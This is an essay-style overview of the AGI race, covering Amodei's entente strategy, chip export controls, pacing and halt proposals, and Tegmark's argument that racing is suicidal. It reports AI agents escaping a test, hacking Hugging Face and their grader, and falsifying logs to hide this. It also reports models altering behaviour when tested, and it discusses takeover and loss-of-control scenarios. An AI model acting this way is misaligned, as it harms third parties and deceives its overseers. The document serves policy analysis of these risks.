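# The AGI entente and whether rivals can agree to control powerful AI

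## Who is racing, and what an agreement would have to restrain

Several companies and two governments are competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning artificial intelligence (AI) that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Many of the people building it now think the competition is itself a danger, because a developer that fears falling behind has a reason to cut short its safety work. Since 2023, people have disputed whether rivals could agree to restrain one another and what exactly they would have to restrain. The dispute became much more pressing in the second half of 2026.

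### The companies and the two governments

The main American competitors are Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google, which makes Gemini; Meta, which owns Facebook; and Elon Musk's xAI, which the press now often calls SpaceXAI because it has joined Musk's rocket company. The leading Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. A company that trains the most capable models of its time is called a frontier developer, or informally a frontier lab.

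Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). These are one competitor's estimates, but Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, gave a similar assessment at a panel covered in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. He said the United States is ahead, and China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

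American talk of a race with China dates from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan for the country to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how technology companies took up the idea, often to fend off regulation. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told the Senate in 2018 that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. The article also argues that the idea of a race may be wrong about what China's government wants from AI. It is persuasive about who has profited from the idea, but the idea could still be true, and senior officials now act on it. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," the US Treasury Secretary said in remarks quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

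### What they are building, and what could go wrong

There is no agreed test for when AGI has arrived, which makes a treaty about it harder to write. But by November 2026 AI was "surpassing human capabilities in domain after domain", as Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people in nearly every field, which goes beyond AGI. But on September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered the US government to say "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* reported. A US policy on "super intelligence" may therefore be about ordinary chatbots.

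The main physical ingredient is compute, the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI. More compute has tended to produce more capable models. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argued in June 2026 that another year or two of this growth would probably be enough for what he calls "powerful AI". One government can also withhold chips from another. The United States uses export controls to limit sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and Amodei wants it to keep doing so even while it negotiates with Beijing about safety.

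Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. An incident in July 2026 showed that even the best systems can fall far short of this. OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of a large group of agents, which are AI models that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents escaped the test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, though nobody had asked them to attack it. They also tried to hack the program that was grading them. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that nearly 700 agents were involved and that they falsified logs to hide their actions.

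The damage was small, but people worry that the same behaviour in a more capable system could end in loss of control, in which humans can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei guessed that within six to twelve months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He is well placed to have an informed view, but he offers no calculation to support this guess.

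In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. Claude already writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its own systems, according to Freedom Bunker, and Logan Kilpatrick of Google said in September that the company was seeing early signs of self-improvement too. Today's AI can't do all of this work without people, though Amodei thinks that may be possible in the near future. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* connects self-improvement to loss of control, because any weakness in how people secure, monitor or shape a model matters far more once that model builds the next one. Self-improvement also makes a small lead matter more, since a company that gets there a few months early might use those months to pull away.

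### Why competition bears on safety

Testing a model, finding out why it misbehaves and training the fault away all take time. In late 2026 Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei called this delay "very substantial", which fits his own account of the gaps between companies, since six weeks is about half of a three-month lead over the nearest rival. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, likewise said in posts quoted by the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that monitoring and safety cases (structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe) have "significant costs".

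A company that bears these costs alone gives its rivals time. All of them might prefer that everyone slow down, yet each still has reason to keep going, a situation that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares to the prisoner's dilemma. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites a precedent from aviation, where pressure to catch up with Airbus led Boeing to hide the limitations of its 737 Max, and people died as a result. AI's situation is worse in one respect, because AI companies lack the strong regulator that aircraft makers already had.

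Not everyone accepts that competition makes AI less safe. The investor David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, says that legal liability already makes misaligned systems costly for companies, and two chief executives have added that customers will abandon agents that misbehave. Aditya Sinha replies in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* that the OpenAI agents attacked outsiders, whose losses customers don't take into account, and that courts act only after the harm is done. He seems right about customers, but his point about liability is less decisive, since the prospect of a lawsuit can also change what a company does beforehand.

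Amodei argues that competition can be made to work for safety. In what he calls the "Race to the Top", a company shows that it can succeed while following a careful practice, recruits start asking for that practice, and rivals copy it. He concedes that this works best for whoever is in front, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that what Amodei concedes is most of the problem, because the strategy draws others into the race to superintelligence as well as the race to be careful, and because what counts as careful is still inadequate.

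### The kinds of agreement

Coordinated control here means any arrangement in which rival states or companies jointly limit how they build or use powerful AI. Proposals vary widely in how much of the race they would cover.

**Reporting incidents** affects it least. Washington and Beijing are discussing a channel through which each would warn the other of a dangerous AI incident. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring its major companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and probably assign technical staff to the job. Each side would give up secrecy about its own failures. An honest account of how an agent escaped may reveal what the agent can do and where its developer's defences are weak, and Triolo expects the channel to last only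 if the two sides can protect such information.

Amodei thinks the most feasible agreement between hostile governments is a **ban on "certain narrow and obviously dangerous uses"** of AI, such as making biological weapons. The United States and China would give up little new, since both already belong to the 1972 convention against biological weapons. Most of the burden would fall on companies, which would have to avoid the banned uses themselves and prevent their users from pursuing them.

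**Testing before release** takes away a company's freedom to choose its own launch date. How much it takes depends on who has the last word, and in July 2026 the heads of three leading labs each favoured a different model, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared:

- Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a release, as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft.
- Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted a standards body that the industry pays for and the government oversees, like the one for American stockbrokers. Its reviews would start out voluntary.
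- Altman wanted an international forum under American leadership, on the pattern of the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify countries and companies and use access to frontier models and markets as leverage.

Testing also requires companies to give up some secrecy. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, but Mowshowitz reports that evaluators have received less, because even well-meaning companies have intellectual property to protect. Companies that are behind have a different complaint. Sinha argues that requiring a certificate before a model can be sold freezes the ranking of companies as it was when the rules took effect.

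Some schemes attach a heavier consequence to a failed test. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that if a frontier developer's model turns out to have dangerous capabilities, that developer should pause the relevant work, and the other participating developers should pause theirs once notified. They would resume only when adequate precautions are in place. A company that joined would accept that a rival's failed test could stop its own research.

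**Limiting the speed of development**, which Amodei and others now call pacing, means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. A simple form is a waiting period. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to help build future models, and Amodei wants Congress to require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh's newsletter *AI* (2026). A far more ambitious proposal from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

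A party that accepts this limit gives up part of the advantage it hoped to gain from going faster. Amodei argues that moving from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" sacrifices little, and compares the idea to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side its deterrent. Sinha objects that a satellite can count missiles, whereas a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks from outside just like one answering questions about recipes. The mathematician Olle Häggström argues that the limit is far too weak to matter. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 85, when the only safe choice is to stop.

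**Halting development** would require the most sacrifice. A company would give up the revenue from better models, a leading country would give up its lead, and everyone would wait longer for any medical and scientific advances those models might have produced. Each party would also have to accept inspections. In a June 2026 post described by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Jack Clark and Marina Favaro of Anthropic said that labs would need to verify that their global rivals had stopped or slowed, so that nobody could use the pause to get ahead in secret.

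Amodei calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz points out that this objection applies only to America stopping alone, and would like Amodei to say whether he would want a halt that bound everyone.

### How the dispute developed

The first prominent call for a halt was an open letter in March 2023 that asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Musk, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it, but Amodei and Altman did not, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. Some AI ethics researchers, including Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, criticized the letter, saying it dwelt on hypothetical threats and ignored existing misuse of AI. No pause followed.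 Amodei still thinks the idea made little sense at the time, because the models of 2023 were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of strong ones, and he compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

In October 2024 Amodei proposed what he called an entente, in which a coalition of democracies would gain a lead in powerful AI and use it to bring other states into a bargain. The physicist Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute had organised the 2023 letter, replied the same month with *The Hopium Wars*. He argued that if the United States fights China in a race to AGI, "the only winners will be machines", and that the strategy therefore fails even at its own aim of protecting American security.

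By the summer of 2026, people inside the AI companies were calling for restraint. In July, 1,134 employees of leading labs signed Pacing the Frontier, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. Amodei was among the signatories. On September 12 he published his own call to slow down. Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed it within two days, and Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" within three days.

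Amodei still wants democracies to lead in AI. In his 2026 plan, he asks American companies to slow down together and Washington to seek an understanding with Beijing. He also proposes tightening the controls that keep advanced chips out of China. Sinha sees an unresolved tension in asking a country to slow down and widen its lead at the same time.

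## The entente strategy of leading first and bargaining afterwards

Amodei proposed the entente in "Machines of Loving Grace", an essay mostly about the good AI could do in fields such as medicine and economic development. He was less hopeful about politics, where he saw "no strong reason to believe AI will preferentially or structurally advance democracy and peace", a line quoted in *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China* (Corr, 2025), a supporter's account of the essay. Powerful AI could serve a dictator as readily as an elected government. Democracies would therefore have to secure a good outcome themselves, and Amodei thought they needed to lead in AI to do it.

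An entente is an understanding between friendly states that is looser than a formal alliance, like the one Britain and France reached in 1904.

### The 2024 proposal

Amodei offered the strategy as his best guess at the time. The key passage, which Tegmark reproduces in *The Hopium Wars*, has six steps:

1. A coalition of democracies secures its own supply of advanced chips and of the machines that make them.
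2. It builds more powerful AI as fast as it can, which Amodei calls "scaling quickly".
3. It blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment.
4. It turns its lead in AI into "robust military superiority". This is the stick.
5. It offers a share of AI's benefits to any country that supports the coalition's efforts to promote democracy. This is the carrot.
6. As more countries join, the remaining adversaries become isolated. Eventually they do better to "give up competing with democracies in order to receive all the benefits".

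The plan ends in an agreement, unlike a plan simply to win. Amodei and his critics both want rivals to stop competing at some point, but they disagree about what has to happen first and how much say the weaker side should have in the terms.

In Corr's version of the bargain, Beijing would receive AI-enhanced goods and services if it stopped its aggression towards Taiwan, Japan and India and in the South China Sea. The democracies would then use AI to defeat Chinese censorship, in the hope that better-informed citizens would build a movement for democracy. Corr presents this as a peaceful route to reform, and it may be one, but the Chinese Communist Party would have good reason to see it as a plan to remove the party from power. That makes the offer much less attractive to the people who would have to accept it.

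### Atoms for Peace and the "eternal 1991"

Amodei compared the carrot to Atoms for Peace, which President Eisenhower launched in 1953. The United States offered other countries help with peaceful uses of nuclear technology, and in exchange they agreed to forgo military uses. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, provided both the help and the monitoring. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) says the programme had notable successes and failures. One failure became public in 1974, when India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

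AI may suit this sort of bargain better than nuclear technology in one respect, because a provider can cut off a country's access to an AI model over the internet but can't easily take back a reactor. The comparison is weakest at the sixth step, where Amodei's plan needs the coalition's strongest rival, which already builds AI close to the best in the world, to give up competing. Atoms for Peace was an offer to countries that did not yet have nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union, which already had them, ran a parallel programme and kept its arsenal.

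Amodei wrote that if all six steps worked, the result could be an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union dissolved that year, leaving the United States without an equal. Two years earlier, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama had argued that liberal democracy might be the final form of human government. Amodei hoped AI could make the advantage democracies held in 1991 last.

The proposal therefore begins with a lead that may be "just a temporary one" and ends with a permanent advantage. A rival can wait out only the temporary lead, so the more credible the last part of the plan is, the more a rival stands to lose by letting the first part succeed.

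### Others who argued for a democratic lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar case in *Situational Awareness* (2024), four months before Amodei. He expected AI systems to take over AI research and compress many years of progress into a year or less. A country that entered this period slightly ahead could come out of it with a decisive military advantage. He compared the result to the Gulf War of 1991, in which a technologically superior coalition destroyed Iraq's army with few losses. He also argued that a comfortable lead would make development safer, because the leading country could give up some of it to get alignment right, while two countries that were nearly level would have to go through the most dangerous period at full speed. The strategy depended on much better security at the AI companies, because a lead is worth little if a rival can steal the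 model.

Zelikow and colleagues want "democratic advantage" for a more defensive reason. They argue that a government can't know what a hostile state might do with advanced AI unless its own evaluators work with the most advanced models, in some cases by deliberately training models to be harmful. They compare this to vaccine research, which requires scientists to handle dangerous pathogens. Their essay takes no position on whether AGI is near and treats whether governments should push for it as a separate question, so someone could want democracies at the frontier without wanting them to race to AGI.

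Zelikow and colleagues also divide the coalition into three circles, whereas Amodei's has only one. The smallest, starting with the United States and Britain, would do secret defensive work. The second, a wider group of countries that supply AI hardware, might share the benefits of safe AI with states that accept safeguards, as in Atoms for Peace, although Zelikow and colleagues call this only "worth considering". The widest circle would include China and share scientific knowledge about AI safety.

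Tegmark wrote that RAND, an American research organisation with close ties to the US military, also used the word "entente". In a footnote to "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei said "entente strategy" was the title of a forthcoming RAND paper, but RAND does not appear to have published one under that title. The closest published work may be the Zelikow essay, because its four authors included Jason Matheny, whom the Hoover Institution identified as RAND's president and chief executive.

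RAND's later work doesn't endorse the entente strategy. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, set out six possible strategies and complained that Washington had paid little attention to choosing one. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, warned that an all-out race to AGI would itself pose serious national security risks for the United States.

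### Why supporters think the lead matters

"AI-powered authoritarianism seems too terrible to contemplate," Amodei wrote in 2024. He gave a fuller argument in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. Dictators depend on soldiers, police and censors to carry out their orders, and some of these people will refuse. Amodei argues that powerful AI would remove this limit. An AI system could read all of a country's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, and armed drones could then follow those people around. The population would find such a government very hard to overthrow because it would have no comparable AI of its own.

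He thinks that a country without powerful AI would be just as helpless against one that had it. He considers two things that might protect it:

- Nuclear weapons might deter an attack. Amodei replies that AI may find ways to locate nuclear submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches. A takeover by propaganda and surveillance might also never produce a clear moment at which to retaliate.
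- Better defences might keep up with better weapons. Amodei replies that the defender would need AI about as good as the attacker's. If each generation of AI helps to build the next, whoever is ahead may be impossible to catch.

All of this is conjecture. He says so about the nuclear part, where he argues only that the stakes are too high to risk it. The argument about self-improvement also applies to every country, so China has the same reason to fear an American lead as Americans have to fear a Chinese one.

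How much weight the argument deserves depends partly on a probability that entente supporters and their critics estimate differently. A commenter on *The Hopium Wars* wrote it as a formula:

P(permanent autocracy) = P(permanent autocracy, if people keep control of AI) × P(people keep control of AI)

Two people can agree that the first term on the right is high and still disagree about the entente, because one thinks the second term is low. For that person, it hardly matters which government builds the system first. Amodei doesn't treat control as assured. According to Corr, Amodei put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at 10 to 25 percent in 2023. But he thinks the odds of control are good enough for it to matter a great deal who is in charge.

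The second reason is that refusing to build powerful AI would not prevent it. "If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast," Amodei wrote in January 2026. He thought the method was simple and the rewards were enormous, and he saw no way to make authoritarian countries join a halt without some means of enforcement. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) rejects this kind of argument, saying that AI technologists use "the pretense of an AI arms race" to discard the safety thresholds of the nuclear age. Both could be right, since technologists could also use a real race as an excuse.

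The third reason is that withholding chips from autocracies for a few years would give democracies time, which Amodei called "a buffer that they can 'spend' on building powerful AI more carefully". This argument makes the entente a safety proposal as well as a plan for geopolitical advantage, and it is the part of the proposal that is easiest to test against evidence.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, adds that a close race can also make governments reluctant to regulate, and that Chinese developers are already less careful about safety. As of 2025, only three of the top 13 had published any safety evaluation results. In a US government test that used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. The test measured resistance to misuse, so it is weaker evidence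 about loss of control. American developers have had that problem too, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face two months after the paper came out.

The paper describes two versions of the year 2028. In the first, Washington has closed the gaps in its chip controls, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and most of the world runs on American AI. China doesn't match that year's American models until 2029 or 2030, and the United States has considerable leverage over Beijing on AI governance and trade. In the second, Washington has done nothing and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China adopts AI faster at home and sells cheap, good-enough systems abroad, so it may come out ahead overall despite having weaker models. The paper presents both versions as illustrations and doesn't assign them probabilities. It also leaves out the outcome that would most undermine the strategy,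 in which the United States tightens its controls and China keeps up anyway.

### How export controls protect the lead, and how they leak

Amodei calls chips and chipmaking tools "the single greatest bottleneck to powerful AI". The coalition can withhold them because companies in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands together make the best chips, the memory they need and the machines that produce both. China has talent, data and plenty of cheap energy, but it can't yet buy or build the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and it struggles to make high-bandwidth memory in large quantities.

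A developer short of chips can't train such large models, and it can serve fewer customers, which reduces the revenue it has for the next model. It can also run fewer experiments. Anthropic argues that developers need compute for the experiments that lead to more efficient methods, which answers the common objection that scarcity will force Chinese engineers to invent such methods. As AI does more of the research, a developer with fewer chips will also have fewer AI systems doing research.

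Critics also say the controls push China to build its own chip industry sooner. Anthropic replies that China's big state chip programmes began years before the controls and still haven't closed the gap. According to an analysis it cites, Huawei will produce about 4% as much total processing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Anthropic also quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of receiving controlled American chips "huge, really huge" and dismissed the idea that imports would slow China's progress towards self-sufficiency. This is fairly good evidence about the next few years but weaker evidence about the 2030s, which supporters of the controls mostly accept. Amodei's case depends on his belief that the critical period will be over by then.

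Anthropic describes the controls as "incredibly successful" and their evasion as "an open secret". The two claims are compatible if Chinese developers would be level or ahead without the controls. Anthropic says these developers stay close by three routes.

The simplest way around the export controls on chips is smuggling. US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers containing advanced chips to China. DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned chips, according to American officials and press reports that Anthropic cites.

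Chinese companies can also rent chips that never enter China. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, train their main models on American chips in South-East Asian data centres. This was legal because US export law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use.

The third route is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Anthropic says that Chinese developers have opened thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models and obtain similar abilities at a fraction of the cost. Chip controls limit this only indirectly, because a developer still needs some compute to train on the answers. American companies can look for suspicious accounts. They can also withhold their best models, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, but they lose sales by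 doing so. Anthropic wants Congress to make such distillation clearly illegal, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee has unanimously passed a bill against it.

A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 deals with the second route. It requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The US government can now regulate a data centre in Malaysia, for example, because of the chips inside it. The effect could be large. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. But the rule has been in force for only two weeks, which is too short to show how strictly Washington will enforce it.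 It also does nothing about distillation and may make smuggling more profitable.

### How large the lead is

The United States is far ahead in money and chips but much less so in the models themselves. For private investment, Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* cites a ratio of more than 23 to one in 2025, from Stanford University's AI Index.

| What is compared | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
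| Private AI investment, 2025 | $286 billion in the US, $12.4 billion in China (leaving out much Chinese state funding) | Stanford AI Index, in Brookings |
| Chip output, 2026 | Huawei at 4% of Nvidia's processing power | Analysis cited by Anthropic |
| Total compute, if the US tightens its controls | US with about 11 times as much as China | Study cited by Anthropic |
| Ability to make frontier chips in quantity, January 2026 | China several years behind | Amodei |
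| Best models, May 2026 | US at least several months ahead | Anthropic |
| Best models, November 2026 | US rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead | Amodei |
| Best models in 2028, if the US closes the leaks | US 12 to 24 months ahead | Anthropic |

Anthropic or its chief executive supplied most of these figures, and Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies it wants to restrict. But the estimates for models fit with those of Epoch AI, an outside research group that tracks AI progress, which calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. The last row, unlike the others, is a forecast of what would happen if Washington took Anthropic's advice.

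An advantage of ten or twenty to one in resources has so far produced a lead of less than a year. Anthropic attributes the small gap to the leaks. If that is right, the November rule and any action on distillation should widen the gap during 2027. But catching up may take far fewer resources than leading, because a follower already knows what works. In that case, the gap may stay near its present size and not reach 12 to 24 months, however well the controls work.

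### Whether anyone would spend the lead on safety

A leader that is six months ahead and wants to stay at least three months ahead can give up three months of its lead. It could stop for three months or work at half speed for six, while its rival continues as before. With an 18-month lead and the same margin, it could work at half speed for two and a half years. Today's lead therefore allows for a delayed release, while the lead Anthropic hopes for would allow for a serious research programme. Even the longer period may not be enough, because nobody can say how long it will take to make a superhuman system safe. Tegmark's case against the entente starts from his belief that AGI will come well before a way to control it.

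This calculation assumes that the rival's speed is fixed. A rival that depends on distillation would slow down when the leader did, so the lead would last longer. But a rival that improves its own models with AI might speed up.

Even if the United States leads China, individual companies have to decide whether to slow down. An American company that used up six months of the lead would fall behind its American rivals long before Moonshot or DeepSeek caught up. Amodei argued in January 2026 that a common legal framework and industry standards could manage the race inside the democracies. This seems right in principle, and without something like it the lead is of little use to any single company. But he added that American policymakers had largely rejected even mild proposals for regulation and chip controls. He blamed the trillions of dollars at stake and called this problem "the trap".

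Anthropic's paper casts some doubt on whether a leader with a comfortable margin would slow down. In its good scenario for 2028, the American lead "is growing", and the United States uses its advantage to strengthen its cyber defences, sell AI abroad and set international rules. The scenario includes no period in which American developers go more slowly to make their systems safer. A government that has worked for years to get ahead, and is enjoying the growth that results, may find new reasons to stay as far ahead as possible.

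Supporters can point out that since then, Anthropic delayed its next model's main training in late 2026, and Amodei has called on all American developers to slow down together. Those are real sacrifices, which a company interested only in winning would not have made. They also suggest that companies may be willing to use a lead of months to slow down, without waiting for a lead of years. But they can't show how Washington would behave with a larger lead.

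### How rivals and allies might react

Under the entente strategy, the coalition announces in advance that it will seek military superiority and use it to isolate those who hold out. This gives rival governments a reason to speed up their own AI development, and Tegmark thinks China almost certainly will. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* objects to the whole outlook, and criticises Amodei for treating China as an existential threat and never mentioning the United Nations. Amodei says he has no animus towards China, and that he worries about it most because it combines strong AI, an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state.

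Anthropic responds to the charge of provocation by arguing that China already has its own reasons to compete. Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, and its military strategists see AI as their way to overtake the United States. This argument is convincing for chips, where the state effort plainly came before any American provocation. It is weaker for AGI, because wanting a strong AI industry is different from wanting to reach superintelligence before anyone else, and American talk of a permanent advantage might turn the first ambition into the second. Supporters' better answer is that a more determined China would still be short of chips, but this makes their case depend heavily on the chip controls.

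A rival that can't catch up may also consider using sabotage or force while it still can, if it expects to be at the leader's mercy in two years. The leader could reduce this danger by showing that it won't use its AI to threaten other states' survival. The entente strategy makes that hard, because it relies partly on the threat of facing a superior enemy to persuade holdouts.

Amodei acknowledges that the coalition's own members are also a problem. In his list of those who might use AI to seize power, democracies with strong AI come second, after the Chinese Communist Party, and AI companies come fourth. Armies and police forces have traditionally needed many people, some of whom would refuse to turn on their fellow citizens, but with AI a handful might be enough to operate an army of drones. He notes that some of the safeguards against such abuse are already eroding in some democracies.

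His remedy is to use AI for national defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He would rule out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. He also supports new civil liberties laws, because existing American law may not stop a government from recording every public conversation and having AI analyse them all. These limits are sensible, but the entente gives the coalition's leading government an overwhelming advantage over everyone outside the coalition. Outsiders would have to trust that government's courts and legislature to restrain it, though they have no vote there.

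Something like the coalition already exists. The Trump administration leads a group called Pax Silica, which aims to protect the supply chain for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Its first partners were Israel, Singapore, Japan, South Korea, Australia and the United Kingdom, according to Gizmodo's *Trump Administration Wants to Achieve ‘Pax Silica’ Through AI*. Howell (2026), in *Pax Silica*, traces the idea to Amodei's essay and fears that Washington could turn AI against any country that defies it. The resemblance is clear, but it doesn't prove that officials got the idea from him. The membership also differs from his description. Singapore is not a full democracy by most measures, and the first six partners did not include Taiwan, which makes the most advanced chips, or the Netherlands, which makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. A shared interest in supply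 chains seems to have mattered more than the partners' form of government.

Anthropic expects success to hold the allies together. As American AI improves, it expects more countries to side with the United States and strengthen its lead. This is plausible, since no other group of countries can come close to American spending. But access to American AI works as an incentive only because the United States can withdraw it, and allies know this. Giambertoni (2026), in *The Transatlantic Artificial Intelligence Calculus*, another RAND paper, calls European scepticism about depending on the United States "neither irrational nor hostile". The controls also cost some allies more than others. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, faces limits on its sales to China. Giambertoni considers these limits necessary but points out that they put pressure on the revenue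 that pays for ASML's research, on which American hardware depends.

Brookings advises countries in this middle position to stop spreading money across small national projects and to concentrate on critical and regulated uses of AI, where security and legal control matter more than price. They would still depend on foreign AI for most purposes, but they would have somewhat more freedom to refuse when Washington or Beijing asks them to take a side.

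## The argument that nobody wins the race and that rivals have reason to stop it

The entente strategy works only if the winner of the race keeps control of the AGI it builds. Tegmark argued in *The Hopium Wars* that whoever builds AGI first will probably lose control of it, so even a government that cares only about its own power should want the race to stop. Other writers have since reached the same conclusion from different starting points, and some have drafted treaties.

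### The suicide race

Tegmark's argument runs as follows:

1. People will probably learn to build AGI before they learn to control it.
2. If the West races to build AGI, China almost certainly will too, and both will cut corners on safety.
3. An AGI that nobody controls is a catastrophe for everyone, including the country that built it.
4. The race is therefore a "suicide race". Winning an arms race leaves a country in a better position than losing it would, but a suicide race ruins both sides "if either one crosses the finish line".

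The argument depends mostly on the first premise, because if people could control AGI, the race to build it would be an ordinary arms race that someone could win. Supporters of the entente largely accept the third premise, since Amodei and Aschenbrenner also write that smarter-than-human AI could take over, but supporters expect to keep control of it. The second premise helps explain why the first might come true. A race leaves less time for alignment research, and Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that it encourages secrecy and makes it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together on safety.

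Tegmark's first premise is that loss of control is probable, but his conclusion that building AGI first would be suicide holds only if loss of control is nearly certain. If it were 60% likely, building AGI would be a terrible gamble, and at 10% some governments might accept the gamble to stop a rival from getting there first. Most of the replies to Tegmark rely on this gap between his premise and his conclusion.

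The third premise is also more likely to hold for superintelligence than for AGI. People might be able to stop a misbehaving system that is only about as capable as they are. Tegmark expects AI to stay at that level only briefly, and quotes the computer scientist Alan Turing, who predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and take control.

### Whether control is falling behind

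In 2024 Tegmark supported the first premise mostly with evidence about the state of the research. He complained that companies train their models not to say bad things, which is different from training them not to want bad things, and compared this to teaching a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. He also predicted that the first AGI would be a hybrid of a language model with memory, databases and other software, and he thought research on controlling such hybrids barely existed.

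The prediction about hybrids has held up well, since the most capable systems of 2026 are agents that use many tools. Some of them have behaved as Tegmark feared. Rendall and colleagues cite the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face as evidence that AI systems will knowingly violate rules in pursuit of a reward. They also report that frontier systems can often detect when someone is testing them, and sometimes change their behaviour in response. This second finding may be more worrying, because developers rely on tests to learn whether their alignment methods have worked, and a model that behaves well only during tests would pass.

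AGI also looks closer than it used to. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, their combined forecast was a 50% chance that AI could outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Rendall and colleagues note that many people now expect AGI within a decade, and that a few think it has already arrived.

This evidence makes the first premise more plausible than it was in 2024 but doesn't prove it. Failures in today's systems show that today's methods are unreliable, but they are weaker evidence about the methods developers will have when they build AGI, particularly if AI also speeds up safety research.

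Tegmark challenged his readers to publish a plan for controlling AGI, and two commenters on *The Hopium Wars* tried. One proposed training models on large amounts of artificial data that illustrate human values, before the models become capable enough to fool their evaluators. The other wanted agents to check the likely results of each major action against their goals and a written set of ethical rules. This commenter also proposed building the first AGI to follow instructions, so that it could help align its successors.

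Tegmark pointed out that the first plan contained no proofs and no numerical limit on the risk, which regulators demand for aircraft and reactors. The commenter replied that formal proof was unnecessary and that several imperfect safeguards could together be good enough. Tegmark is right that nobody has a plan that would satisfy an aviation regulator. But most technologies worked before anyone could prove that they would, so the lack of a proof is a reason for caution but doesn't mean the plan will fail.

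*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a difficulty with the hope that AI will solve alignment for us. An early AGI may not be able to solve it quickly. A more capable one would have a better chance, but building it means taking a larger risk before alignment is solved.

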